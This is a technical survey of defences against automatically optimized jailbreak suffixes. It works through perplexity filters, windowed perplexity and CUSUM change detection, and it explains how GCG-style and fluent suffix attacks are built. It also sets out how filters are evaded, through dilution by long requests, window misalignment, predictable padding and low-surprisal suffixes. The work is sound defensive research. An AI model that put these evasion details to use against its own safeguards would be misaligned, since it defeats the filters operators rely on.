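# Detecting optimized adversarial suffixes with perplexity filters and change-point methods

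## Adversarial suffixes and the quantities used to detect them

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that a language model answers the request instead of refusing it. A computer program finds the string by testing candidates against one or more models and keeping what works. The first widely known suffixes of this kind, from 2023, looked like gibberish, and a simple statistical filter could detect them because a language model gives gibberish a very low probability. Later search methods produced suffixes that read more or less like ordinary prose, and the same filters miss many of them. Researchers have since looked for other traces, among them a lasting shift in the model's uncertainty that begins where the suffix begins. Both the old filters and the newer detectors use the probabilities a model computes as it processes a prompt.

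### Tokens, system prompts and refusals

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other candidates. English tokens are mostly whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has twelve words and 27 tokens. To write an answer, a chatbot picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

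A chatbot continues a text made up of a system prompt followed by the user's message. The system prompt is an instruction from the service's operator that sets the model's role and tone. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the software silently adds it to whatever the user types. A minimal system prompt might tell the model that it is a helpful assistant and should answer concisely, but real ones can run to many pages. The system prompt normally stays fixed within a deployment, so CPD Online, a detector from 2026, can use it as a sample of normal text.

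Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions on building a weapon. A refusal is typically a short apology followed by a statement that the model cannot help. The model generates it the same way it generates any other continuation. Training has made the opening words of an apology very probable after a harmful request and the opening words of a helpful answer very improbable. But those probabilities depend on all the preceding text, and the user controls much of it.

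### The objective of the search and its results

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this dependence into an optimization problem. Write $r$ for the harmful request, $a$ for the suffix and $y$ for a short affirmative opening, the sort of phrase with which a compliant answer begins. The search looks for the suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible:

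$$\max_{a}\; P(y \mid r, a).$$

The objective covers only the first few words of the answer. This is often enough because the model conditions each new token on the ones it has already produced, so an answer that begins by agreeing tends to continue that way. The method is called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

GCG suffixes worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran the search on two small open models together, with a 20-token suffix, and got harmful answers in 79% of attempts on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. On three models not used in the search, the rates were 70%, 12% and 4%. Zou and colleagues found that their strings also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude available at the time. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention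 Hijackers* (Ben-Tov and colleagues, 2025) reports that certain GCG suffixes work on many requests not used in the search, while others work on far fewer.

Adversarial suffixes have since become less transferable between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG strings from small open models on GPT-5 and found that the attacks did not transfer. However, the tests used instructions planted in material that an AI agent retrieves, a somewhat different attack from a user's own harmful request. Weaker transfer also does little to protect open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run the search on it directly.

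An *optimized suffix* is text that an automated search has found and that an attacker appends to a request to make a model comply. It therefore begins at a specific point, where the request ends. The definition excludes many jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios written by hand and requests rephrased to sound legitimate, which need not have such a boundary. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026), which introduced CPD Online, formally defines an adversarial message as an ordinary request up to some token and a suffix from that token on.

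### Gibberish and fluent suffixes

The GCG objective does not reward readability. The search keeps any text that raises the probability of an affirmative opening, even a fragment of code followed by half a foreign word. The resulting suffixes are gibberish, so the first defence was to filter out text that is too improbable.

The obvious reply for an attacker is to search for text that the model also finds probable. The product of such a search is a *fluent suffix*. Four families of attack come up again and again in later benchmarks, usually next to GCG:

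- AutoDAN, by Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, builds the suffix from left to right and weighs readability against success at each token.
- AutoDAN-HGA, an unrelated method with nearly the same name by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN*, breeds meaningful text with a genetic algorithm.
- AdvPrompter, by Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *AdvPrompter*, is a second language model whose training taught it to write readable suffixes in seconds.
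- BEAST uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play at once, and has settings that trade readability against success.

Fluency is a matter of degree here. "Fluent" describes the kind of text the search favoured, and a human reader may still find a fluent suffix odd.

### Surprisal, perplexity and next-token entropy

Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$ of a prompt and $x_{<t}$ everything before it. The *surprisal* of the token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

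$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A token's surprisal is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Many papers call surprisal negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The detection papers use natural logarithms, which give surprisal in nats. Base 2 gives bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a stretch of $T$ tokens:

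$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reports perplexities of more than 1,000 for nearly 90% of its GCG prompts. Perplexity computed over the user's whole message is called *whole-prompt perplexity*. Some authors skip the exponential and put their threshold on the mean surprisal, which makes no difference to which prompts they flag because the exponential preserves order.

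*Next-token entropy* describes the model's uncertainty before the token arrives. It averages over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, each weighted by its own probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

This formula for entropy does not include the actual token $x_t$. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022), a study of human readers, describes entropy as the surprisal expected at a position given only the preceding words. Surprisal itself is calculated for the word that actually appears there.

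Suppose, for example, that the prompt is "The train to Leeds was late", that each word is one token, and that the model considers only a few candidates at each position.

| Token that came | Its probability | Surprisal | Probabilities of all candidates | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.25 | 1.39 | four at 0.25 | 1.39 |
| train | 0.125 | 2.08 | eight at 0.125 | 2.08 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.69 | one at 0.5, two at 0.25 | 1.04 |
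| Leeds | 0.0625 | 2.77 | sixteen at 0.0625 | 2.77 |
| was | 0.5 | 0.69 | two at 0.5 | 0.69 |
| late | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.36 |

The surprisals add up to 7.73 and have a mean of 1.29, so the perplexity is $e^{1.29}$, or about 3.6. The mean entropy is 1.39. The entropy at the last position is $0.9 \times 0.11 + 0.09 \times 2.41 + 0.01 \times 4.61$, or about 0.36, which is low because the model puts most of the probability on one token.

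If the sentence instead ends in "purple", the candidate with probability 0.01, the surprisal of the last token rises from 0.11 to 4.61, and the perplexity of the sentence more than doubles, to about 7.7. The entropy column does not change, because the model's predicted distribution for the sixth token is the same in both cases.

"Purple" affects entropy starting at the next position, where the model predicts what comes after it. The entropy at the first token of a suffix therefore depends only on the request before it, and the suffix starts to affect entropy at its second token. Entropy and surprisal can also differ over longer stretches. When each token in a run is the most likely of many low-probability candidates, entropy is high at every step, but surprisal is lower than the entropy.

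### Where the probabilities come from

A defender needs token probabilities for the prompt. Whoever runs the protected model already has them, because the model computes a distribution at every position as it processes the text. Logits, the raw scores from which the model derives these probabilities, work equally well. Surprisal and perplexity require only the probability of the token that appeared at each position, while entropy requires the whole distribution.

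A defender who cannot see inside the protected model can score the prompt with a smaller, freely available one, as Alon and Kamfonas did with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Perplexities from different models are not comparable, however. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects the value, so a threshold chosen for GPT-2 has to be reset for a different model. GPT-2 also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a longer prompt has to be scored in pieces, and the way it is split affects the perplexity. On one standard body of text, Hugging Face obtained a perplexity of 19.44 for a large version of GPT-2 with separate pieces and 16.44 with overlapping ones, because the overlap gives the model more context for each prediction.

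### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector gives each prompt a score. The defender picks a *threshold* and flags every prompt that scores above it. On a test set with known labels, this produces four counts: attacks flagged (true positives, $tp$), benign prompts flagged (false positives, $fp$), attacks missed (false negatives, $fn$) and benign prompts passed (true negatives, $tn$). Most of the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

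*Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, $tp/(tp+fp)$. *Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector flags, $tp/(tp+fn)$. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign prompts that it flags, $fp/(fp+tn)$, and it is the figure that ordinary users feel. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}.$$

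If a threshold flags 800 of 1,000 attacks and 200 of 1,000 benign prompts, its precision and recall are both 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8. Its false positive rate is 20%.

If the threshold is low enough to flag everything, recall is perfect and precision is one half, so F1 is $2000/3000$, or 0.67. Tuning the threshold to maximize F1 will produce this result when the detector's score is uninformative. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that labeling every example positive maximizes expected F1 when a score carries no information. The baseline for F1 on a balanced test set is therefore 0.67, and a detector at 0.74 has covered about a fifth of the distance from there to a perfect score of 1. Some researchers prefer F2, which gives recall more weight, because they consider a missed attack worse than a rejected question. Flagging everything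 gives an F2 of 0.83.

Flagging every prompt sets a floor for F1 that depends on the share $b$ of prompts that are attacks. The floor is $2b/(1+b)$, which is only 0.02 when one prompt in a hundred is an attack. The F1 of real detectors also falls when attacks are rare. A detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.8 when half the prompts are attacks. When one in a hundred is an attack, about 4% of its alarms are genuine and its F1 is 0.07, although its recall and false positive rate haven't changed.

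*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold or on the proportion of attacks among the prompts. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than benign prompts, which can happen with a perplexity filter if a suffix is more predictable than what people normally type. AUROC counts performance at every false positive rate, including rates that no service would tolerate. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ widely in how many attacks they catch when the defender allows only one false alarm per hundred benign prompts.

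## Mathematical analysis of whole-prompt and windowed perplexity

The formula behind a perplexity filter shows much of what the filter will miss, before anyone runs an attack on it.

### Dilution in whole-prompt perplexity

Suppose that a request has $n$ tokens with a mean surprisal of $r$, and that the suffix after it has $m$ tokens with a mean surprisal of $s$. The logarithm of the whole-prompt perplexity is then a weighted average of the two:

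$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{nr + ms}{n+m}.$$

Suppose a request averages 3 nats per token (a perplexity of about 20) and a 20-token gibberish suffix averages 8. If the request also has 20 tokens, the whole prompt averages 5.5 nats and its perplexity is about 245, twelve times that of the request alone. If the request has 180 tokens, the average is $(540+160)/200 = 3.5$ nats and the perplexity is about 33. The suffix is equally improbable in both cases, but a perplexity of 33 would not be unusual for an ordinary question.

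With $T$ as the logarithm of the threshold, the attack passes when

$$n(T-r) \ge m(s-T).$$

At $T=4$ (a perplexity of about 55), an 80-token request is long enough to hide the suffix. At a perplexity of 1,000, about the best single threshold for Alon and Kamfonas's data, six tokens are enough. Most of their GCG prompts still scored above 1,000, so the suffixes, the requests or both must have been harder for GPT-2 to predict than this example assumes. With a 20-token request at 3 nats per token, the suffix would need 10.8 nats per token to bring the prompt to a perplexity of 1,000, the same as a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

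Adding easily predicted text lowers a prompt's perplexity, even if that text is nonsense. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) describes a fluent sentence whose perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long run of nonsense words preceded it. Repetition can have the same effect. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) repeated the last ten tokens of Wikipedia passages twelve times, and the average perplexity dropped from 412 to 4.8. Alon and Kamfonas found perplexities below 18 for prompts containing the row of twenty exclamation marks with which GCG starts its search. Those prompts were not fluent English, and they did not work as attacks.

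### Windows and where they fall

A windowed filter averages over $w$ tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

$$\mathrm{WPPL}_w = \exp\Big(\max_i \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=i}^{i+w-1} s_t\Big).$$

In the example, a ten-token window inside the suffix has a mean of 8 nats per token and a perplexity of about 2,980, and a longer request does not dilute either value. Jain and colleagues built such a filter by splitting the prompt into separate ten-token chunks and flagging the prompt if any chunk's perplexity was too high.

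Separate windows can split a suffix because the defender does not know where it starts. If $j$ of the $w$ tokens in a window belong to the suffix, the window's mean is $r + (j/w)(s-r)$. With ten-token windows, a 10-token suffix that fills one window exactly gives a perplexity of 2,980. If half the suffix falls in one window and half in the next, both windows have a mean of 5.5 nats, or a perplexity of 245. Separate windows are certain to include one full window of suffix only if the suffix has at least $2w-1$ tokens, which is 19 for $w=10$. Overlapping windows that move one token at a time need only $w$ tokens.

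When the prompt's length is not a multiple of $w$, the leftover tokens are at the end of the message, where the suffix is. A program that drops them can leave up to $w-1$ suffix tokens unscored, and one that scores them as a shorter window gets a noisier perplexity value there than elsewhere.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used non-overlapping windows for the perplexity filters that they compared with CPD Online. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) instead uses overlapping windows of eight tokens, and scores them with counts of short token sequences rather than a neural network. It gives a good reason for fixing the window length, which is that averages over the same number of tokens are comparable. A single threshold therefore has the same meaning for every window, but not for whole prompts of different lengths.

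Windows that straddle the start of the suffix can still raise an alarm, but they locate the suffix poorly. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's tests on LLaMA-2-7B with windows of 5 to 20 tokens, the alarm began before the suffix and ran into it in 23% to 38% of all flagged prompts, a total that includes benign prompts.

### No window length suits every suffix

A short window is noisy, because one rare word can push up its average. A long window is steadier but may take in more request than suffix. To see how these effects balance, suppose that surprisals in ordinary text vary independently around their mean with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over a window then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. The best-placed window contains $\min(m,w)$ suffix tokens, so it exceeds the ordinary mean by this many standard deviations:

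$$\frac{s-r}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\min(m,w)}{\sqrt{w}}.$$

The value grows with the square root of $w$ until the window is as long as the suffix, and after that it shrinks. With $s-r$ at 5 nats and $\sigma$ at 2.5, overlapping windows give:

| Window length | 5-token suffix | 10-token suffix | 20-token suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
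| 20 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

In each column, the best window is the one that matches the suffix in length, but the attacker chooses that length. A window of ten tokens is a fair compromise, since its value is about 30% below the best for both the 5-token and the 20-token suffix. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths against suffixes of these three sizes and also found that ten was best on average.

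However, the table understates how well very short windows perform. A one-token window has twenty chances to flag a 20-token suffix, and real surprisals are skewed, with a few very large values that a single-token filter detects well. Of the six models that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested, two did best with a window of one token, three with ten and one with fifteen. None did best with twenty, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute to the benign text that such a long window includes in its average.

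A defender could run windows of several lengths side by side, but each would add false alarms. CUSUM in effect searches over all window lengths at once.

### Taking the maximum over a long prompt

The maximum is what defeats dilution, and it has a price. If each benign window has a probability $q$ of exceeding the threshold, and the windows are independent, a benign prompt with $N$ windows triggers a false alarm with probability

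$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

Suppose the chance $q$ that a benign window triggers a false alarm is one in a thousand. If windows are independent, a 100-token prompt, which has ten separate windows of ten tokens, has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance is 18% for a 2,000-token prompt and 63% for a 10,000-token prompt. Real windows are not independent, because hard passages such as blocks of code cluster together, so the true chance may rise more slowly with length, but it still rises. At the same threshold, overlapping windows increase the chance somewhat, because they include all the separate windows and many more, although neighbouring windows share most of their tokens.

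Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest window score in AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests, so by construction none of those requests triggered the filter without a suffix. That is little evidence of how the filter would handle a pasted contract of several thousand tokens. A defender could instead raise the threshold with the length of the prompt. Under the assumptions of the table, and with normally distributed averages, a false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 230 for ten windows and about 435 for two hundred. A gibberish suffix at 2,980 is far above both. But surprisals in real text have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the required thresholds are likely to be higher.

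### Why ordinary prompts score high

Alon and Kamfonas found that some benign prompts had perplexities ten times those of the attacks. Many were very short, and those with high perplexity tended to contain foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols.

Short prompts score high partly because the first tokens of any text are hard to predict. The model has little context for them, as *StarCoder* (2023) notes when explaining its perplexity measurements on code. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, good Wikipedia passages of under 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000 with a large version of GPT-2, and scores stabilized only above about 100 tokens. In one example, a 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero has a perplexity of 77.3, and the 10-token sentence that follows it has a perplexity of 187.9 when scored alone. Averaging the log-probabilities of all 27 tokens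 from these separate scores would give the pair a perplexity of about 107. The measured value was 60.6 because the second sentence is easier to predict after the first.

A single odd token can also dominate the perplexity of a short prompt. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and that misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. If one token adds an extra 10 nats of loss, the perplexity of a five-token prompt rises more than sevenfold, while that of a 200-token prompt rises by 5%. Alon and Kamfonas got no perplexity value for one-word messages such as "thanks" when they scored them alone. Scoring a message after the system prompt and the earlier conversation would give these messages a value, and should lower the perplexity of many other short prompts.

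No single threshold suits all topics because code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind. Yet code is often more predictable than prose. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that broadly trained models had perplexities of roughly 2 to 4 on eleven programming languages, counting tokens as a compiler would. A model trained only on Python scored 2.95 on Python and between about 7 and 20 on the other ten. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) found that mathematics commonly had lower perplexity than its other datasets under three fairly modern models. The scoring model's unfamiliarity with the material therefore explains a good part of the high scores, which makes GPT-2 a poor choice for a service whose users are programmers.

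Some perplexity spikes remain even with a better model. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports a highest token perplexity of 1 for clear snippets and 555 for confusing ones, while the average rises only from 1 to 9. A one-token window at that peak would have a perplexity of 555, but the perplexity of a ten-token window would be below 2 if the other nine tokens were nearly certain, which is an argument against very short windows. Long random strings are a bigger problem because no model can predict them. If each token holds three random digits, its surprisal averages at least 6.9 nats, and a ten-token window inside a serial number has a perplexity of about 1,000.

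Other languages raise two problems. The first is again that the model may be unfamiliar with the text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, performed worse on multilingual material with GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English and gives weaker, less stable probabilities for other languages. The second is how the model splits text into tokens. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that the small model TinyLlama splits the Indian language Odia almost entirely into single bytes, which makes the sequence about seventeen times longer. An Odia character takes three bytes, so a ten-token window covers about three characters. This can raise or lower perplexity, because the first byte of each character is easy to predict and the last is not. Alshaalan and Rodrigues excluded Swahili and Finnish from one of their tests to avoid extreme tokenization effects.

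One possible remedy is to measure surprisal per byte instead of per token, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends for comparing models with different tokenizers. Languages would still differ, since *TokEval* (2026) found that Tamil and Bengali needed far more bits per byte than German or Spanish with every tokenizer it used.

### What raising the threshold costs

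The defender can easily spare all these users by raising the threshold, say to 1,000, which is high enough for most of the short Wikipedia passages. The whole-prompt filter then misses the 8-nat suffix after any request of six tokens or more. The windowed filter still catches the suffix when a full window lies inside it, but misses a ten-token suffix split evenly between two chunks. Any threshold set for the benign text that is hardest to predict will also miss some attacks on predictable text that a lower threshold would catch.

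Some of the loss is avoidable. High perplexity is normal in a prompt of five tokens but unusual in one of fifty, and a prompt with an appended suffix is never very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore gave a classifier both the perplexity and the number of tokens. A defender could also set separate thresholds for different kinds of text, such as code or each language, but would have to identify the kind first, and a prompt can mix several. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* set its threshold more directly, by choosing an acceptable false positive rate on benign emails. How well such a threshold works depends on how closely later traffic resembles those emails.

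### A suffix at 3.5 nats

Suppose the suffix averages 3.5 nats per token instead of 8. The whole-prompt perplexity is then about 26 when the suffix follows the 20-token request and about 21 when it follows the 180-token request, compared with 20 for the request alone. A ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 33. These values are all ordinary, and they would be ordinary for any choice of window boundaries.

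The windowed score is less useful here than it appears from comparing 33 with 20. A 180-token request alone has eighteen separate windows, and under the earlier assumptions about noise, the highest will typically score near 4.4 nats, a perplexity of about 85. The filter would report that window instead of the suffix. A threshold low enough to catch the suffix would flag nearly every request of this length.

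A detector could pick up a small shift more easily by accumulating evidence over a long fluent suffix, provided that the shift lasts. An excess of half a nat per token raises a 20-token average by only 0.9 standard deviations, which is too little to stand out, but it raises a 100-token average by 2.

The analysis so far takes the suffix's surprisal as given and does not show whether a suffix averaging 3.5 nats per token can also make a model comply. It does limit the number of candidates. A 20-token continuation with a mean surprisal of at most 3.5 nats has a probability of at least $e^{-70}$. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so there can be at most $e^{70}$ such continuations, or about $10^{30}$. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ sequences of that length, so requiring low surprisal rules out nearly all of them, though the number left may still be enormous. These counts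 do not show how many of the remaining sequences work as attacks, or whether a search could find one with reasonable effort.

Optimizers in 2023 struggled to satisfy both aims at once, and Jain and colleagues wrote that year that this weakness might or might not change rapidly.

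## Mathematical analysis of sequential change detection

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to detect a small shift that begins at an unknown moment, a problem they call *quickest change detection*. They first studied it for factory inspection.

### The quickest-detection problem

A detector receives measurements $z_1, z_2, \dots$ one at a time. For a prompt, each could be the surprisal or the next-token entropy at one position, standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary text. The measurements follow a known distribution $p_0$ through some unknown token $\nu$ and another distribution, $p_1$, after it. After each measurement, the detector either raises an alarm or waits, based only on the measurements so far.

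A detector can fail by raising an alarm too early or too late. The *average run length*, written $\gamma$, is the mean number of tokens before an alarm when no change occurs. The *detection delay* is the number of tokens between the start of the change and the alarm. A higher alarm threshold lengthens both. A detector that never raises an alarm has an infinite $\gamma$, so the aim is to find the detector with the shortest delay among those whose $\gamma$ meets a set minimum.

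The natural measure of evidence is the *log-likelihood ratio* of a measurement, $\log\,(p_1(z)/p_0(z))$, which is positive when $p_1$ explains the measurement better than $p_0$ does. Its average is negative before the change and positive afterwards. The average after the change is the *divergence* between the two distributions:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\log \frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}\right].$$

If the observations $z$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and their mean rises from 0 to $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio is $\delta(z-\delta/2)$ and $D=\delta^2/2$. In the earlier example, ordinary text averaged 3 nats per token with a standard deviation of 2.5. A gibberish suffix averaging 8 nats raises the mean by 2 standard deviations, so each of its tokens contributes 2 nats of evidence on average. A fluent suffix averaging 3.5 nats raises it by only 0.2 standard deviations, so each token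 contributes 0.02 nats, a hundredth as much.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The detector raises an alarm at the first token where $W_t \ge h$. The constant $k$ is the *slack* and $h$ is the *alarm threshold*. With $k=0.5$ and $h=3$, the measurements 0.3, −1.2, 0.9, 1.8, 0.4 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0, 0.4, 1.7, 1.6 and 3.2. The alarm comes at the sixth token, even though none of the six measurements would be remarkable alone.

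If the increments are log-likelihood ratios, CUSUM needs no separate slack. For normal observations, dividing the log-likelihood ratio $\delta(z-\delta/2)$ by $\delta$ gives $z-\delta/2$, so the right slack is half the shift the defender wants to detect. The defender rarely knows that shift. Basseville and Nikiforov's textbook *Detection of Abrupt Changes* suggests using the smallest shift that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would be most harmful to miss. CUSUM is then optimal only for the chosen shift.

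A long, predictable request dilutes the suffix's effect on whole-prompt perplexity. Resetting the sum at zero prevents this, because the request cannot push the sum below zero before the suffix starts.

The recursion above detects only increases. A suffix that is more predictable than the text before it pushes the sum toward zero and raises no alarm. Page's remedy was a second CUSUM on the negated measurements. If the two sums have equal run lengths, the pair has about half the run length of either, so the defender has to raise the threshold somewhat.

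### CUSUM as a search over all windows

The highest value that CUSUM reaches on a prompt equals the largest sum of $z_t-k$ over any contiguous stretch of the prompt, or zero if every such sum is negative.

To prove this, let $S_t$ be the plain sum of $z_i-k$ over the first $t$ tokens, with $S_0=0$. The first step is to show that

$$W_t = S_t - \min_{0\le i\le t} S_i.$$

Both sides are zero at $t=0$. If the equation holds at $t-1$, then $W_{t-1}+z_t-k$ equals $S_t$ minus the lowest earlier sum. Taking the maximum with zero is the same as including $S_t$ in that minimum, so the equation also holds at $t$. Since $S_t-S_i$ is the sum over tokens $i+1$ to $t$, $W_t$ is the largest sum over stretches that end at $t$, and the maximum of $W_t$ over the prompt is the largest sum over all stretches.

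A 2,000-token prompt has about two million stretches, and CUSUM searches them all with a few operations per token. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) proves the same identity for log-likelihood ratios, where the highest CUSUM value is the maximum-likelihood statistic for a change that starts and ends at unknown points. Ordinary text after a suffix therefore cannot lower the highest value. The token after the last reset before that value is the maximum-likelihood estimate of where the change began.

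By the identity, a stretch of $L$ tokens is enough for an alarm if its mean is at least

$$k + \frac{h}{L}.$$

A windowed filter applies one threshold to windows of one length, while CUSUM applies a lower threshold to longer stretches. CUSUM's sensitivity still varies with length. The mean of $L$ independent measurements with unit variance has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{L}$, and CUSUM's threshold, measured in these standard deviations, is lowest at $L=h/k$. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, this minimum is at ten tokens, where the mean must be 3.16 standard deviations above normal. For 5 or 20 tokens, it must be 3.35 standard deviations above normal, only 6% more. With a fixed ten-token window, the threshold at these lengths is 41% higher than at ten tokens.

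### Slack and the average run length

The slack determines how fast the average run length grows with the threshold. For independent, normally distributed measurements with variance 1, Basseville and Nikiforov give approximations due to the statistician David Siegmund. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $z_t-k$, and let $b=h+1.166$. The constant corrects for the fact that the sum moves in jumps and overshoots its boundaries. Then

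$$\text{run length} \approx b^2 \quad (\mu=0), \qquad \text{run length} \approx \frac{e^{-2\mu b}-1+2\mu b}{2\mu^2} \quad (\mu\neq 0).$$

Ordinary text has mean 0 after scaling, so $\mu=-k$ before a change.

| Threshold $h$ | Average run length, slack 0 | Average run length, slack 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 119 |
| 5 | 38 | 938 |
| 10 | 125 | 141,000 |
| 20 | 448 | 3.1 billion |
| 43.9 | 2,031 | about $7\times10^{19}$ |

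With zero slack, the sum has no downward drift. It wanders a distance that grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so it reaches $h$ after about $h^2$ tokens. With slack 0.5, each ordinary token lowers the sum by half a unit on average, so only a rare run of high values can raise it to the threshold, and the run length therefore grows exponentially with $h$.

The approximations are good at moderate values of $h$. For $h=3$, Basseville and Nikiforov report an approximate run length of 17.36 with zero drift, where the numerically exact value is 17.3. With a drift of −0.5, the approximation is 118.6 and the exact value is 112.2. An older formula without the correction gives 9 and 32. The same equations give the delay after a change, with $\mu=\delta-k$. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, simulated a chart with slack 0.5. For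 shifts of 0, 0.5 and 1, the simulated run lengths were 198, 21.7 and 7.3 tokens, and the formula gives 200, 21.7 and 7.3.

Thresholds of 5 with slack 0.5 and 29.5 with slack 0 both give an average run length of about 940 tokens. When the mean rises by one standard deviation, the first setting takes about 10 tokens to raise an alarm and the second about 30, if both sums start at zero. The mean that a stretch must reach differs just as much:

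| Length of stretch | Mean needed, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | Mean needed, $k=0$, $h=29.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 5.90 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.95 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Zero slack is thus better for a faint shift that lasts more than about 50 tokens, but poor for a short suffix. It also makes the estimated start of the suffix less reliable, because the sum already averages about 7 after 100 ordinary tokens and may have last reset well before the suffix. CPD Online uses zero slack in its main setting and so makes this trade-off, although Alshaalan and Rodrigues choose its threshold to maximize F1, not to reach a given run length.

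### The optimality results of Lorden and Moustakides

To say that one rule is quicker than another, the theory needs a single figure for delay, and the delay depends on when the change occurs and on what came before it. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed taking the worst case over both. Sokolov and colleagues state the criterion as

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\tau-\nu \,\big|\, \tau>\nu,\ z_1,\dots,z_\nu\big],$$

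where $\tau$ is the time of the alarm and "ess sup" is the worst history of measurements, leaving out histories of probability zero. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes it as the longest average delay guaranteed regardless of behaviour before the change. For CUSUM, the worst history is any that leaves the sum at zero.

Lorden proved that CUSUM with log-likelihood ratios is asymptotically optimal under this criterion. As the required run length grows without limit, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest any rule can achieve approaches 1. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first optimality result for worst-case change detection. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at finite run lengths. Sokolov and colleagues state this result for every run length of at least 1, while Basseville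 and Nikiforov state it for run lengths above a minimum that is small in most practical cases.

Both theorems assume that the measurements are independent, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are known, the increments are the true log-likelihood ratios, and the change is permanent. Moustakides's improvement concerns the run length.

The 2021 survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls Lorden's delay pessimistic because it considers the worst possible measurements before the change. Moshe Pollak's 1985 alternative averages over those measurements and takes the worst case only over the moment of change. Some pessimism is reasonable for adversarial prompts, though, because the person who adds the suffix usually also writes the request before it and can choose words that leave the sum at zero.

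### The bound on delay

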